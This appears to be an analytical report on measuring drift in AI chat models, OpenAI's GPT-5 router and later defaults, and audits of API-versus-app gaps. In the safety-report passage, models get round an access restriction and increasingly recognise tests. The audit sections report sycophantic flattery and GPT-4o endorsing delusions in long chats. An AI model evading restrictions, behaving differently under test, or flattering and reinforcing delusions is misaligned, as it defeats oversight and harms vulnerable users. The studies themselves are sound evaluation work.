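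To check later whether a model has got worse, a user can save perhaps 200 tasks with known answers in the first week, together with the model's replies, and then run the same tasks again when a problem is suspected. The set should include questions with different correct answers, so that a change in the model's default answer is not mistaken for a change in skill, and formatting should be graded separately from content. Without such a record there is little to check. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an experienced Codex user wrote that something felt "off" about the model but could not say what. He may well have been right, but nobody could confirm it from his description.

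The company's launch scores are a poor substitute for a saved record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An outsider would need the same harness to compare a later result with that figure. OpenAI changed several of Astra's published results after launch, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, so it helps to keep a dated copy of the page.

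Testers also need to know exactly which version answered, because a provider can point a general API name at a newer model, as apparently happened with ChatGPT-5 within two months. In February 2026 a Codex user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed it had become slower and turned on the program's logs. According to the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the user found the model name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in one entry. That is much better evidence than a feeling that the answers are worse, though a single entry cannot show how many people OpenAI rerouted.

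Some of Astra's users tried to identify the model from its answers. 快科技 recommended a web page that sets three random challenges and examines the numbers a model picks when asked to choose at random, since each model tends to favour certain numbers. The method might reveal a substitute, but it does not measure the quality of the answers, and 快科技 gives no error rate for it. If 10,000 people tried the page and it wrongly identified a substitute in 5% of cases, 500 of them would have a screenshot that wrongly suggested a downgrade. Testing the page on known versions through the API would show how often it makes this mistake.

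### How many runs a test needs

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some answers will change even if the model has not. Chen and colleagues gave each GPT-3.5 snapshot the same opinion survey twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls repeated runs of one version a null test. It reviews several earlier studies of drift and finds that none stated how small a change its method could detect.

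For a simple pass-or-fail test, this limit is easy to estimate. If the success rate is p and each round uses n new tasks, then

standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With a 70% success rate and 200 tasks in each round, the standard error of the difference between rounds is 4.6 points, so a fall of less than about 9 points (two standard errors) could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in both rounds gives a more precise result because most grades will not change. The table shows how many tasks are needed for a given fall to equal two standard errors. The last column assumes that 12% of grades change, which is close to the share of GPT-4's answers on a medical exam that differed between March and June 2023, when its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%.

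| Fall in success rate | New tasks in each round | Same tasks in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 170 | 44 |
| 5 points | 670 | 190 |
| 3 points | 1,870 | 530 |

Even at these sizes, a tester would miss a real fall of that amount about half the time. A programmer with twenty favourite prompts could detect a very large fall, but not a 3-point loss like the one Claude Code's brevity instruction may have caused. Faults that affect few people are also hard to see in an average. When the routing bug of August 2025 began, it affected 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, so the score on a test spread evenly over all traffic would have fallen by less than a point even if every affected answer had been wrong.

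### Finding the cause

Once a tester has established that scores fell, the settings help explain why, so each run's record should include the app version, reasoning effort, tools, account tier and, where the company publishes it, the system prompt. It also helps to run the tasks both at the app's default settings and through the API with a dated model and fixed effort.

| Result of the second round | Likely explanation |
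|---|---|
| App and API scores both hold steady | Fading novelty, harder tasks, or a fault the test does not cover |
| App score falls but recovers at higher effort | A lower default effort |
| App score falls at every effort level, API score holds | A change to the system prompt, harness or router |
| Only long or resumed sessions get worse | Lost context, as in Claude Code's second fault |
| API score falls for the same dated model | A fault in the servers, as in 2025 |

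Steady accuracy scores do not prove that fading novelty caused the complaints, so that explanation needs a separate test. A tester could show users saved answers from their first week beside new answers to the same prompts, in random order and without dates. If users chose the older answers about half the time, they could not see the decline they had complained about. If they clearly preferred the older answers but accuracy scores had held steady, the model's style had probably changed in a way they disliked.

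## The GPT-5 launch and the choice of which model users get

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. The name covers several models, and a router picks which one answers each message. Before the launch, users who wanted something other than the default, GPT-4o, had to pick it from a menu, and few did. OpenAI has since repeatedly changed who gets which model. These decisions changed how many people got answers from its strongest model, but not what that model could do.

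### How the router chose a model

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, that answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

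OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model. GPT-5 used a router to choose for them. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models had been around since about 2018, and that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 had also used a router.

OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that the company did not disclose the router's design. OpenAI also did not disclose the signals' weights, which matter for the same reason as the weight on thumbs ratings did in April 2025. Someone who gets a fast, wrong answer and does not notice the error will neither switch models nor mark the answer down. If people also dislike waiting, a router trained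 mostly on their reactions will use the fast model too often, and only the correctness signal will counteract this.

A short message can also pose a hard question. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes a user who uploads algebra and asks only "look okay?" The algebra contains a mistake, but two successive fast models began by calling it correct. Both then noticed that the answer did not fit the equation. The older model wrongly concluded that there was no solution, while the newer one found the mistake and solved the problem. A reasoning model can check the algebra before it starts answering, but the wording of the request doesn't show that a reasoning model is needed.

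In the invented example below, one message in five is hard. The fast model answers 95% of easy messages and 40% of hard ones correctly. The reasoning model answers 97% and 80% correctly, but each answer costs ten times as much. The router sends three-quarters of the hard messages and 5% of the easy ones to the reasoning model.

| Set-up (all figures invented) | Messages that get reasoning | Right on hard questions | Right overall | Cost per message |
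|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 0% | 40% | 84% | 1.0 |
| Users choose, and rarely do | 1% | 42% | 84% | 1.1 |
| Working router | 19% | 70% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Reasoning for everyone | 100% | 80% | 94% | 10.0 |

If the router fails and every message goes to the fast model, accuracy on hard questions drops from 70% to 40%, although neither model has changed. The overall score falls by only 6 points because most messages are easy.

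### Launch day and the return of GPT-4o

The router failed on launch day. Sam Altman said this "autoswitcher" was down for much of the day, which may have made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was (9to5Mac, 2025). OpenAI promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Developers could avoid the router by calling the reasoning models directly through the API.

Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that GPT-5 "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers. Users complained that it struggled with basic tasks, and some commentators took the launch as a sign that AI progress was stalling. The fault can explain bad answers on the first day but not later ones.

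Many users were also upset about losing the older models. Willison (2025) pointed out that these disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Existing chats with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5, and chats with the reasoning model o3 opened in GPT-5 Thinking. On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

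Users probably wanted GPT-4o more for its manner than for its ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier models on benchmarks, but users complained about GPT-5's formal tone. Subscribers who switched back to GPT-4o may therefore have got a more likeable model with lower benchmark scores.

OpenAI later announced, in January 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models, including GPT-5 itself, from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Users had at most six weeks' notice. A similar protest followed in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the model's fans called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

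### How many people used reasoning models

A few days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Willison (2025) remarked that the earlier figures showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

The figures count people rather than messages. A user who sent one hard question and nineteen easy ones would still count toward the 7%, so the share of messages that got reasoning was probably lower. Altman also did not separate people who chose a reasoning model from those the router sent to one, though LatestLY described the rise as users choosing reasoning. Curiosity about a new product may also explain part of the rise among Plus subscribers.

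Fast Company Middle East used the figures to argue that the public's reaction fell far short of OpenAI's expectations because many people had not been using AI to its fullest extent. That cannot be the whole explanation, since people who had only used GPT-4o had the most to gain from a working router and should have been more impressed by GPT-5 than regular users of o3. But 93% of free users still used no reasoning model on a given day after the launch, so most of them had little chance to notice the difference.

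### The end of automatic routing for free users

The router served free users for about four months. An OpenAI release note, which devicebase reproduces, said that free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. ChatGPT would no longer pass their harder questions to a reasoning model, but users could still select "Thinking" from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the note to 11 December 2025.

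OpenAI said it had made the change "to maximize choice", but its note lists no new option and says only that users could "still" choose reasoning. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more emphasis on speed, arguing that people have learned to equate faster with better and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of giving in.

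OpenAI may also have wanted to keep users. It was trying to meet its year-end target for daily users, and a person who has to wait for an answer may close the app.

OpenAI first removed the router for users who paid little or nothing, which suggests that cost mattered, since they presumably don't dislike waiting any more than subscribers do. But cost cannot be the only reason, because Instant later stopped switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too. The Business plan still offers the router as an option, through a setting called "Higher intelligence" that lets Instant use additional thinking automatically.

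Without the router, the share of free users who get reasoning probably fell back towards its earlier level. This most affects people who do not know that a "Thinking" option exists or that their question needs it.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and the defaults that followed

With automatic routing gone, the quality of the fast model mattered more. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for everyone. In the company's tests on medical, legal and financial questions, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous default, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also made the model's answers shorter and cut back on emoji, while trying to keep its warmth.

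In late June OpenAI updated the model again and announced that it was now "more fun to talk to". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, described this as a change in conversational quality rather than mathematical skill, and noted that many users probably never change the default. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*, the update also made the model better at working out the purpose of a question and answering all its parts.

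One of the improvements was meant to make the model adapt, instead of repeating itself, when a user pushed back on an answer. This is useful if the objection is valid. But tuned models in earlier experiments often abandoned correct answers after an unsupported objection, and a model that adapts more readily might abandon them more often. A tester could check this by objecting to equal numbers of right and wrong answers before and after such an update, and counting how often the model changes each kind.

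The next default seems to have had a different emphasis. In August OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna and updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that Sol now gives more focused answers and corrects the user when simply agreeing would not help. The update applies only to the Chat part of ChatGPT, and the version in Work and Codex did not change. A coding score for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore does not describe the model that subscribers chat with, although the two versions share a name. OpenAI did the same in November with GPT-6.2 Sol, releasing a version adjusted for everyday conversation (MacRumors, 2026).

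### Models and limits in early December 2026

The table combines OpenAI's help pages on ChatGPT's models and on the Business plan.

| Plan | Model in ordinary chat | Most reasoning available in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna, with unlimited text chats | "Think", which also uses Luna |
| Plus | Sol | High |
| Pro ($100 and $200) | Sol | Extra High, and GPT-6 Pro within a weekly allowance |
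| Business Standard | Sol | Extra High, and 15 Pro messages a month |
| Business Premium | Sol | Extra High, and 50 Pro messages a week |

It is unclear which version of Luna free users get. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that GPT-6 Luna would start reaching Free and Go users on 8 October. The help page, updated in early December, still names GPT-5.6 Luna. That part of the page may be out of date, because the wording that GPT-5.6 Luna "is becoming" the default dates from August. A slow or partial rollout could also explain the difference.

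Free users' text chats have been unlimited since August, apart from safeguards against abuse. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds that "Think" has no separate limit unless the user also asks for file processing or other tools. For paying users, *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (Mo, 2026) reports that advanced reasoning in chat, tasks in Work and coding in Codex are to draw on one shared allowance from December, with instant chat exempt. Before the change, a programmer who had used up the Codex allowance could still ask a reasoning model in chat to find a bug. Some subscribers threatened to cancel. OpenAI expects most people to reach their limits no more often than before, but it had not published a comparison.

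The same model can have different limits on different plans. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could take in 16,000 tokens of conversation on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, according to another OpenAI help page. A 15,000-word lease is about 20,000 tokens, so a Plus subscriber could have asked about the whole document, but a free user could not.

### How much better the stronger models score

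OpenAI usually compares a new default with the previous default. Quartz (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 81.2 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 76 on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text. GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 65.4 and 69.2. These figures show that free users' model had improved a lot, but not how far it was behind the best model. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for programmers and power users between the two Instant models.

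OpenAI compared the models more directly in its August announcement. On an internal set of financial, medical and legal questions, Luna and Sol both made far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol. OpenAI did not publish the actual error rates or say how much reasoning each model used. If GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors in 10% of its answers, Luna would have made them in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. Whatever the actual rate, Luna gave only about a fifth more faulty answers than Sol.

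OpenAI's safety report on the October versions of GPT-6 also covers both models. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of the report, Sol followed the system's instructions 99.99% of the time when a user tried to override them, and Luna 99.79%. Luna, the weaker model, behaved better in a test of whether a model would get round a restriction on its access. It got round the restriction in 15.9% of cases, compared with 28% for Sol. OpenAI cautioned that the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the access result hard to interpret.

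Neither comparison includes the strongest model available to subscribers, which in both months was a Pro model and by October ran on GPT-6 Astra. The questions also mostly test factual knowledge and the ability to follow rules. Luna would probably be much further behind on a long proof or a large programming task, where an early mistake can invalidate the work that follows.

On a set of health questions, the average answer from Luna, the free model, grew 81%, from 2,920 characters with GPT-5.6 to 5,289 with GPT-6. OpenAI had advertised more focused answers two months earlier. Sol's average grew less, from 2,894 characters to 4,360, so a user who judges intelligence by length would have seen a bigger improvement in Luna than in Sol.

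### Why the default is a fast model

OpenAI might choose a fast default because people prefer quick answers, because computing is scarce, or because most requests need nothing more.

The company believes customers will pay for speed. Since September it has offered Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra, only on a plan that costs $500 a month. But people who buy that plan want faster answers from the strongest model, which is different from accepting a weaker model to save time. The low use of reasoning models before GPT-5 is also weaker evidence of a preference for speed than it seems, because many users may not have known what the other names on the menu meant. A better test would offer people a quick answer and a reasoned one to their own question, show the waiting time for each, and tell them afterwards which was more accurate.

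Other evidence shows more directly that computing is scarce. In the post that gave his usage figures, Altman said OpenAI would soon explain how it would make "capacity tradeoffs" over the coming months. A year later the company restored five-hour usage limits for Plus subscribers in Work and Codex to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). Mo cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a subscriber on the $200 plan could use about $14,000 worth of computing a month at API prices. These limits mostly apply to agents, which can work for hours on one instruction. Chat costs far less per message, but OpenAI serves a billion people a week. In the invented example, the router more than doubled the cost per message.

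Unlimited use of "Think" costs OpenAI little, because few people press the button and those who do get more reasoning from the cheapest model. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen each year since 2023 to about a thirteenth of what it was the year before, according to Epoch AI research that Mo cites. Reasoning that OpenAI could not afford to give everyone in 2025 may soon be cheap enough to be the default, although by then the strongest model will need more computing.

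The similar error rates of Luna and Sol support the third explanation, at least for factual questions. A stronger model adds little for someone who wants to know whether it will rain on the way home. An average over such questions hides the minority of users for whom a stronger model matters, like the user with the faulty algebra. These users lose most from a fast default, and it is hard for them to notice because they would need to know that the answer was wrong.

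Scarce computing power is probably the best explanation for the choice. The other two explanations show why OpenAI can make it without losing many users. A change in GPT-6 may help to separate cost from speed as explanations. The model can begin its answer while it is still thinking and add to it later, and OpenAI says that answers needing a web search start 44% sooner on average than with GPT-5.6 Instant. This shortens the wait, but OpenAI still has to pay for the reasoning. If most users still get the cheapest model when they no longer have to wait, impatience will be a poor explanation.

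## The same questions put to the API and to the chat interface

Most published scores for AI models come from tests run through the API, so they can mislead people about a chat product that behaves differently. Wang and colleagues at Stanford University found that chat products did slightly worse than the API on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and much worse on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is asking. A Princeton-led audit of long conversations about delusions found an even larger difference for one OpenAI model, but in that case the API version behaved worse.

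### How the Stanford audit worked

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in fast and thinking modes. To test ability, they used 858 questions that an earlier project had picked as the most informative from six large benchmarks. They added 200 questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and 200 expert-level factual questions from AA-Omniscience.

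The ninth test uses posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers took 100 quarrels and told each one from both sides. A model fails if it tells both people they were not at fault, because it seems to be agreeing with whoever asks, which is called moral sycophancy.

The researchers' software typed each prompt into the chat app and sent the same prompt to the API within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They switched off memory and chat history, used accounts on the same plan for each company, and graded both sets of answers with the same software. They ran everything five times between March and May 2026. One researcher checked 1,280 graded answers by hand, mostly ones the software had marked wrong, and found 17 that the software had misread.

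### Where the gap was large

All seven systems scored higher on average through the API than through the chat interface. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The average gap was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The table gives averages over the seven systems.

| Test | API | Chat interface | API lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
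| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| Reddit quarrels (avoiding moral sycophancy) | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

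The Reddit test accounts for more than a third of the average gap, although it measures a model's conversational behavior more than its ability. On the first six tests alone, the API leads by 2.1 points.

A single WinoGrande result also raises the API's lead on the six ability tests. In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank with one of two options, as in "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too big". GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. Without this result, that lead would be 1.7 points.

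All five WinoGrande runs were on 8 March, and the gap varied between them with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A fixed cause, such as the same system prompt in every chat, would probably have produced a steadier gap. ChatGPT may have sent some of the questions to a different model or setting that day, but the researchers could not check this. If ChatGPT had only skipped the reasoning, the score should have been higher, since GPT 5.4 without reasoning still scored 85.4% through the API.

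There was a statistically clear difference between the API and the chat interface in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and test. The API scored higher in 40 of these. In the other two, GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in ChatGPT, by 3.0 points on HellaSwag and 2.5 points on BBQ.

The models were also less consistent in the chat interface than through the API. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, its runs will agree in 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). Average agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat interface, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap was largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 5.6 points, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.7.

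### How the rankings changed

A buyer may care more about which system is best than about exact scores. To compare the two rankings on each test, Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the formula for n systems is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between API and chat interface results averaged 0.52 over the nine tests. On MMLU, GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from second place through the API to sixth in the chat interface, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast rose from sixth to second. Each of these four-place moves adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences, which is 50 for all seven systems, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 50)/(7 × 48), or about 0.11. But almost all the MMLU scores were between 92% and 96%, so a small change in score could move a system several places. On AA-Omniscience,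 where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

The 0.52 figure would be easier to interpret with a baseline, because two batches of API runs would also rank closely matched systems somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues do not report how large that difference is.

One model's lead over another through the API can shrink or reverse in the chat app, which matters to users choosing between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the cheaper Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in the Claude app. GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 3.7 points more than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but only 0.8 points more in ChatGPT. Without WinoGrande, the leads were 4.3 points through the API and 2.4 in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users who switched to the thinking model therefore saw a smaller improvement than the one measured through the API.

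### Trying to imitate the product through the API

If testers could reproduce the chat product by changing API settings, they would not need to test the product itself. Wang and colleagues first added publicly circulating system prompts said to come from the products. They did this for five of the seven systems, giving 45 system-test pairs.

The prompts lowered the API's agreement between runs to 95.4%, close to the products' 94.8%, but did not clearly narrow the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that API and product scores differed, in either direction, by an average of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Their published scores for the 45 pairs give smaller average gaps, 3.8 and 4.2 points, perhaps because the researchers averaged over individual questions.

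If the direction of each gap counts, however, adding the prompts cuts the API's average lead across the 45 pairs in the published scores from 3.4 points to 0.5. Some of this drop comes from cases where the prompt pushed the API's score below the app's. On the Reddit quarrels, Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 85.8% through the plain API, 66.8% in the app and 55.9% through the API with the prompt. GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score through the API fell from 88.3% to 63.0% with the prompt, although ChatGPT scored 91.3%. Without that one result, the average lead with prompts would be 1.1 points.

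System prompts may therefore explain part of the average gap, at least for ChatGPT and Gemini. The lead hardly changed for the two Claude models in this test, from 2.8 points to 2.5. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the HellaSwag result suggests that at least one did not match what ChatGPT was using. A tester could not have used them to predict how a particular product would do on a particular test.

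The researchers also varied the sampling settings, which control how often a model picks a less likely next word. No setting changed accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Raising reasoning effort from low to high made a clear difference in only one of eight comparisons, where GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 92.1% to 94.4%.

These trials covered only HellaSwag and BBQ, where the gaps were small, and not WinoGrande or the Reddit quarrels, where they were largest. Turning reasoning off affects scores much more than lowering it. With reasoning off, GPT 5.4 scored between 82% and 87% on HellaSwag in different batches. A product that sometimes skips reasoning could therefore lose more points than the results at the low setting suggest.

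### The comparison with an older model

Wang and colleagues write that moving from the API to the chat interface can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. They compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 through the API, with reasoning switched off in the newer model, and the scores differed by 4.5 points on average. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API.

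The 4.5 points are an average of absolute differences. The newer model did worse on eight of the nine tests, by up to 9.0 points, and better only on the Reddit quarrels, by 14.4 points. When gains and losses offset each other, going back a version would have raised the average score by 1.3 points. GPT 5.4 Thinking, by contrast, did worse in ChatGPT than through the API on all nine tests.

In this comparison, switching between the API and the app changed scores about as much as switching between the two models. The newer model did not score higher overall on these tests, so the comparison is not evidence that the app cancelled out one version's worth of progress.

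### What may have caused the gap

Part of the gap may come from a difference between models, because Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each app used the same weights as the API. The results also cover only one paid plan per company: Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and ChatGPT Enterprise, which is sold to organisations. The gap may be larger or smaller for ChatGPT's free users.

The audit doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The companies had already tuned the models behind both the API and the chat interface, and the API name for GPT 5.3, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, refers to the chat version. If tuning had lowered a model's scores equally in both, the audit would show no gap between them. Measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing two sets of weights under the same settings, as in the warmth experiments.

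The API scores do not measure latent capability either, because they come from single requests without tools, mostly at default settings. The 3.4-point difference is between two ordinary ways of using a model.

Wang and colleagues also describe one control inconsistently. They state that every question went into a new chat, but write in an appendix that they ran the 200 BBQ questions one after another in a single session, with earlier questions still in the conversation. They repeated BBQ in new chats for two systems and got nearly the same scores, for example 83.1% instead of 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If they did originally use a single session, it probably did not matter on that test.

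### A second test of sycophancy

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used the same collection of Reddit quarrels in almost the same weeks of May 2026, but with 1,000 pairs instead of 100. The table shows how often three models cleared both sides.

| Model | Wang and colleagues: API | Wang and colleagues: chat | Klem and Peters: API | Klem and Peters: chat |
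|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (fast) | 14% | 33% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT 5.3 | 32% | 29% | 20% | 45% |

Both studies found that the Claude and Gemini apps were more sycophantic than the API. Their results for GPT 5.3 differ, even though both used the same API name, so the ChatGPT result remains unsettled. Klem and Peters allowed only a one-word verdict, either at fault or not. Wang and colleagues also accepted longer replies and the verdict that everyone was at fault, which lets a model avoid clearing both sides. Differences between accounts may also have mattered.

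Klem and Peters also tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cleared both sides in 82% of pairs through the API and 43% in the app. The API figure may reflect a tendency to answer "not at fault" regardless of who asks, rather than sycophancy. GPT-4 had a similar tendency to answer "prime" in 2023.

In another part of the study, the models replied freely to 1,000 posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. All four products softened their criticism more often than the API versions did, with gaps ranging from 6 percentage points for DeepSeek to 31 for Claude. GPT-4o graded these replies. On a sample where two human graders agreed with each other, it found softened criticism in 39% of replies, while the humans found it in 20%. The true rates are probably lower than reported, but GPT-4o graded both sets of replies, so overcounting alone would not explain why the products scored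 worse.

Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. If Klem and Peters' own results are typical, many of those studies understate how much flattery the public gets.

### Long conversations about delusions

Benchmarks usually test a single answer, but some of the most serious complaints about ChatGPT concern conversations that lasted hours. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in autumn 2025. They sent each of 14 opening messages, on themes such as conspiracies, manic ideas and pseudoscience, to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT. In one opening message, the user has slept for two hours, sees signs in the lifts of their building and wants a work plan to match.

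Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusions but was not supposed to start them. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each harmful or protective act from 1 to 3. A reply that strongly endorsed a delusion twice and mildly flattered the user once would score 7 for harm. Protective acts included disagreeing, calming the user and suggesting professional help.

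| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Protective acts | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. The difference in harmful acts is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 looks slightly worse in ChatGPT, but its difference in harmful acts is less than half a standard error, and even the larger difference in protective acts could be due to chance. With only 14 conversations in each group, the safest conclusion is that any gap for GPT-5 was much smaller than GPT-4o's.

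Some of the ChatGPT replies attributed to GPT-4o may have come from other models. OpenAI had begun sending some sensitive ChatGPT messages to other models shortly before the test, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it did the same for API requests. One assistant noted that a chat labeled GPT-4o had behaved more like GPT-5. The gap between the API and ChatGPT versions also narrowed as the conversations went on. After the fifteenth turn the two were about equally harmful, so a shorter test would have made ChatGPT look safer than it was.

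Kirgis and colleagues also reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* after its results differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. A similar effect could have contributed to the GPT-4o gap, but probably not enough to explain a fortyfold difference in how strongly the model directed people to outside help.

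### The same name on different dates

The creator of the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted had tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025, just after its launch. On the same 14 openers, harmful acts then outweighed protective ones by about ten to one. In early October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's API scores hardly changed.

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a warning that a safety test can be out of date almost as soon as it is finished. But the reversal probably happened because OpenAI updated the model. The API name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version of GPT-5 is in ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress came out on 3 October and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 lists the August and October versions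 as separate models. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that this update caused the reversal.

A product can also change while the API stays the same. Scarso and colleagues asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects. In late October 2025, the Grok 4 chatbot gave it ratings from 10 to 92 out of 100. Two weeks later, with no new version announced, its ratings ranged only from 70 to 75. The average rating through the API was 24.8 both times, so someone testing through the API would have missed the change.

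In the same study, whether the web product or the API gave the claim more credence depended on the model. GPT-4.1 rated the claim 22 points lower on the web than through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro rated it 21 points higher. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 web runs but always rated the claim 25 through the API.

Content filters differ as well. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how Gemini and ChatGPT handled sensitive statements, and Klem and Peters summarise the result as stricter moderation on the web than through the API. But *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API. No single correction can therefore turn an API score into a product score.

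### What a test report should state

Readers need enough detail about the set-up to judge whether a result applies to the product they use. The cases above suggest recording at least the following.

| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access path | The app, the company's own API or a service such as OpenRouter | OpenRouter results differed from direct ones by up to 10 points |
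| Model | The exact name, and whether it can point to a newer version | gpt-5-chat-latest changed with ChatGPT |
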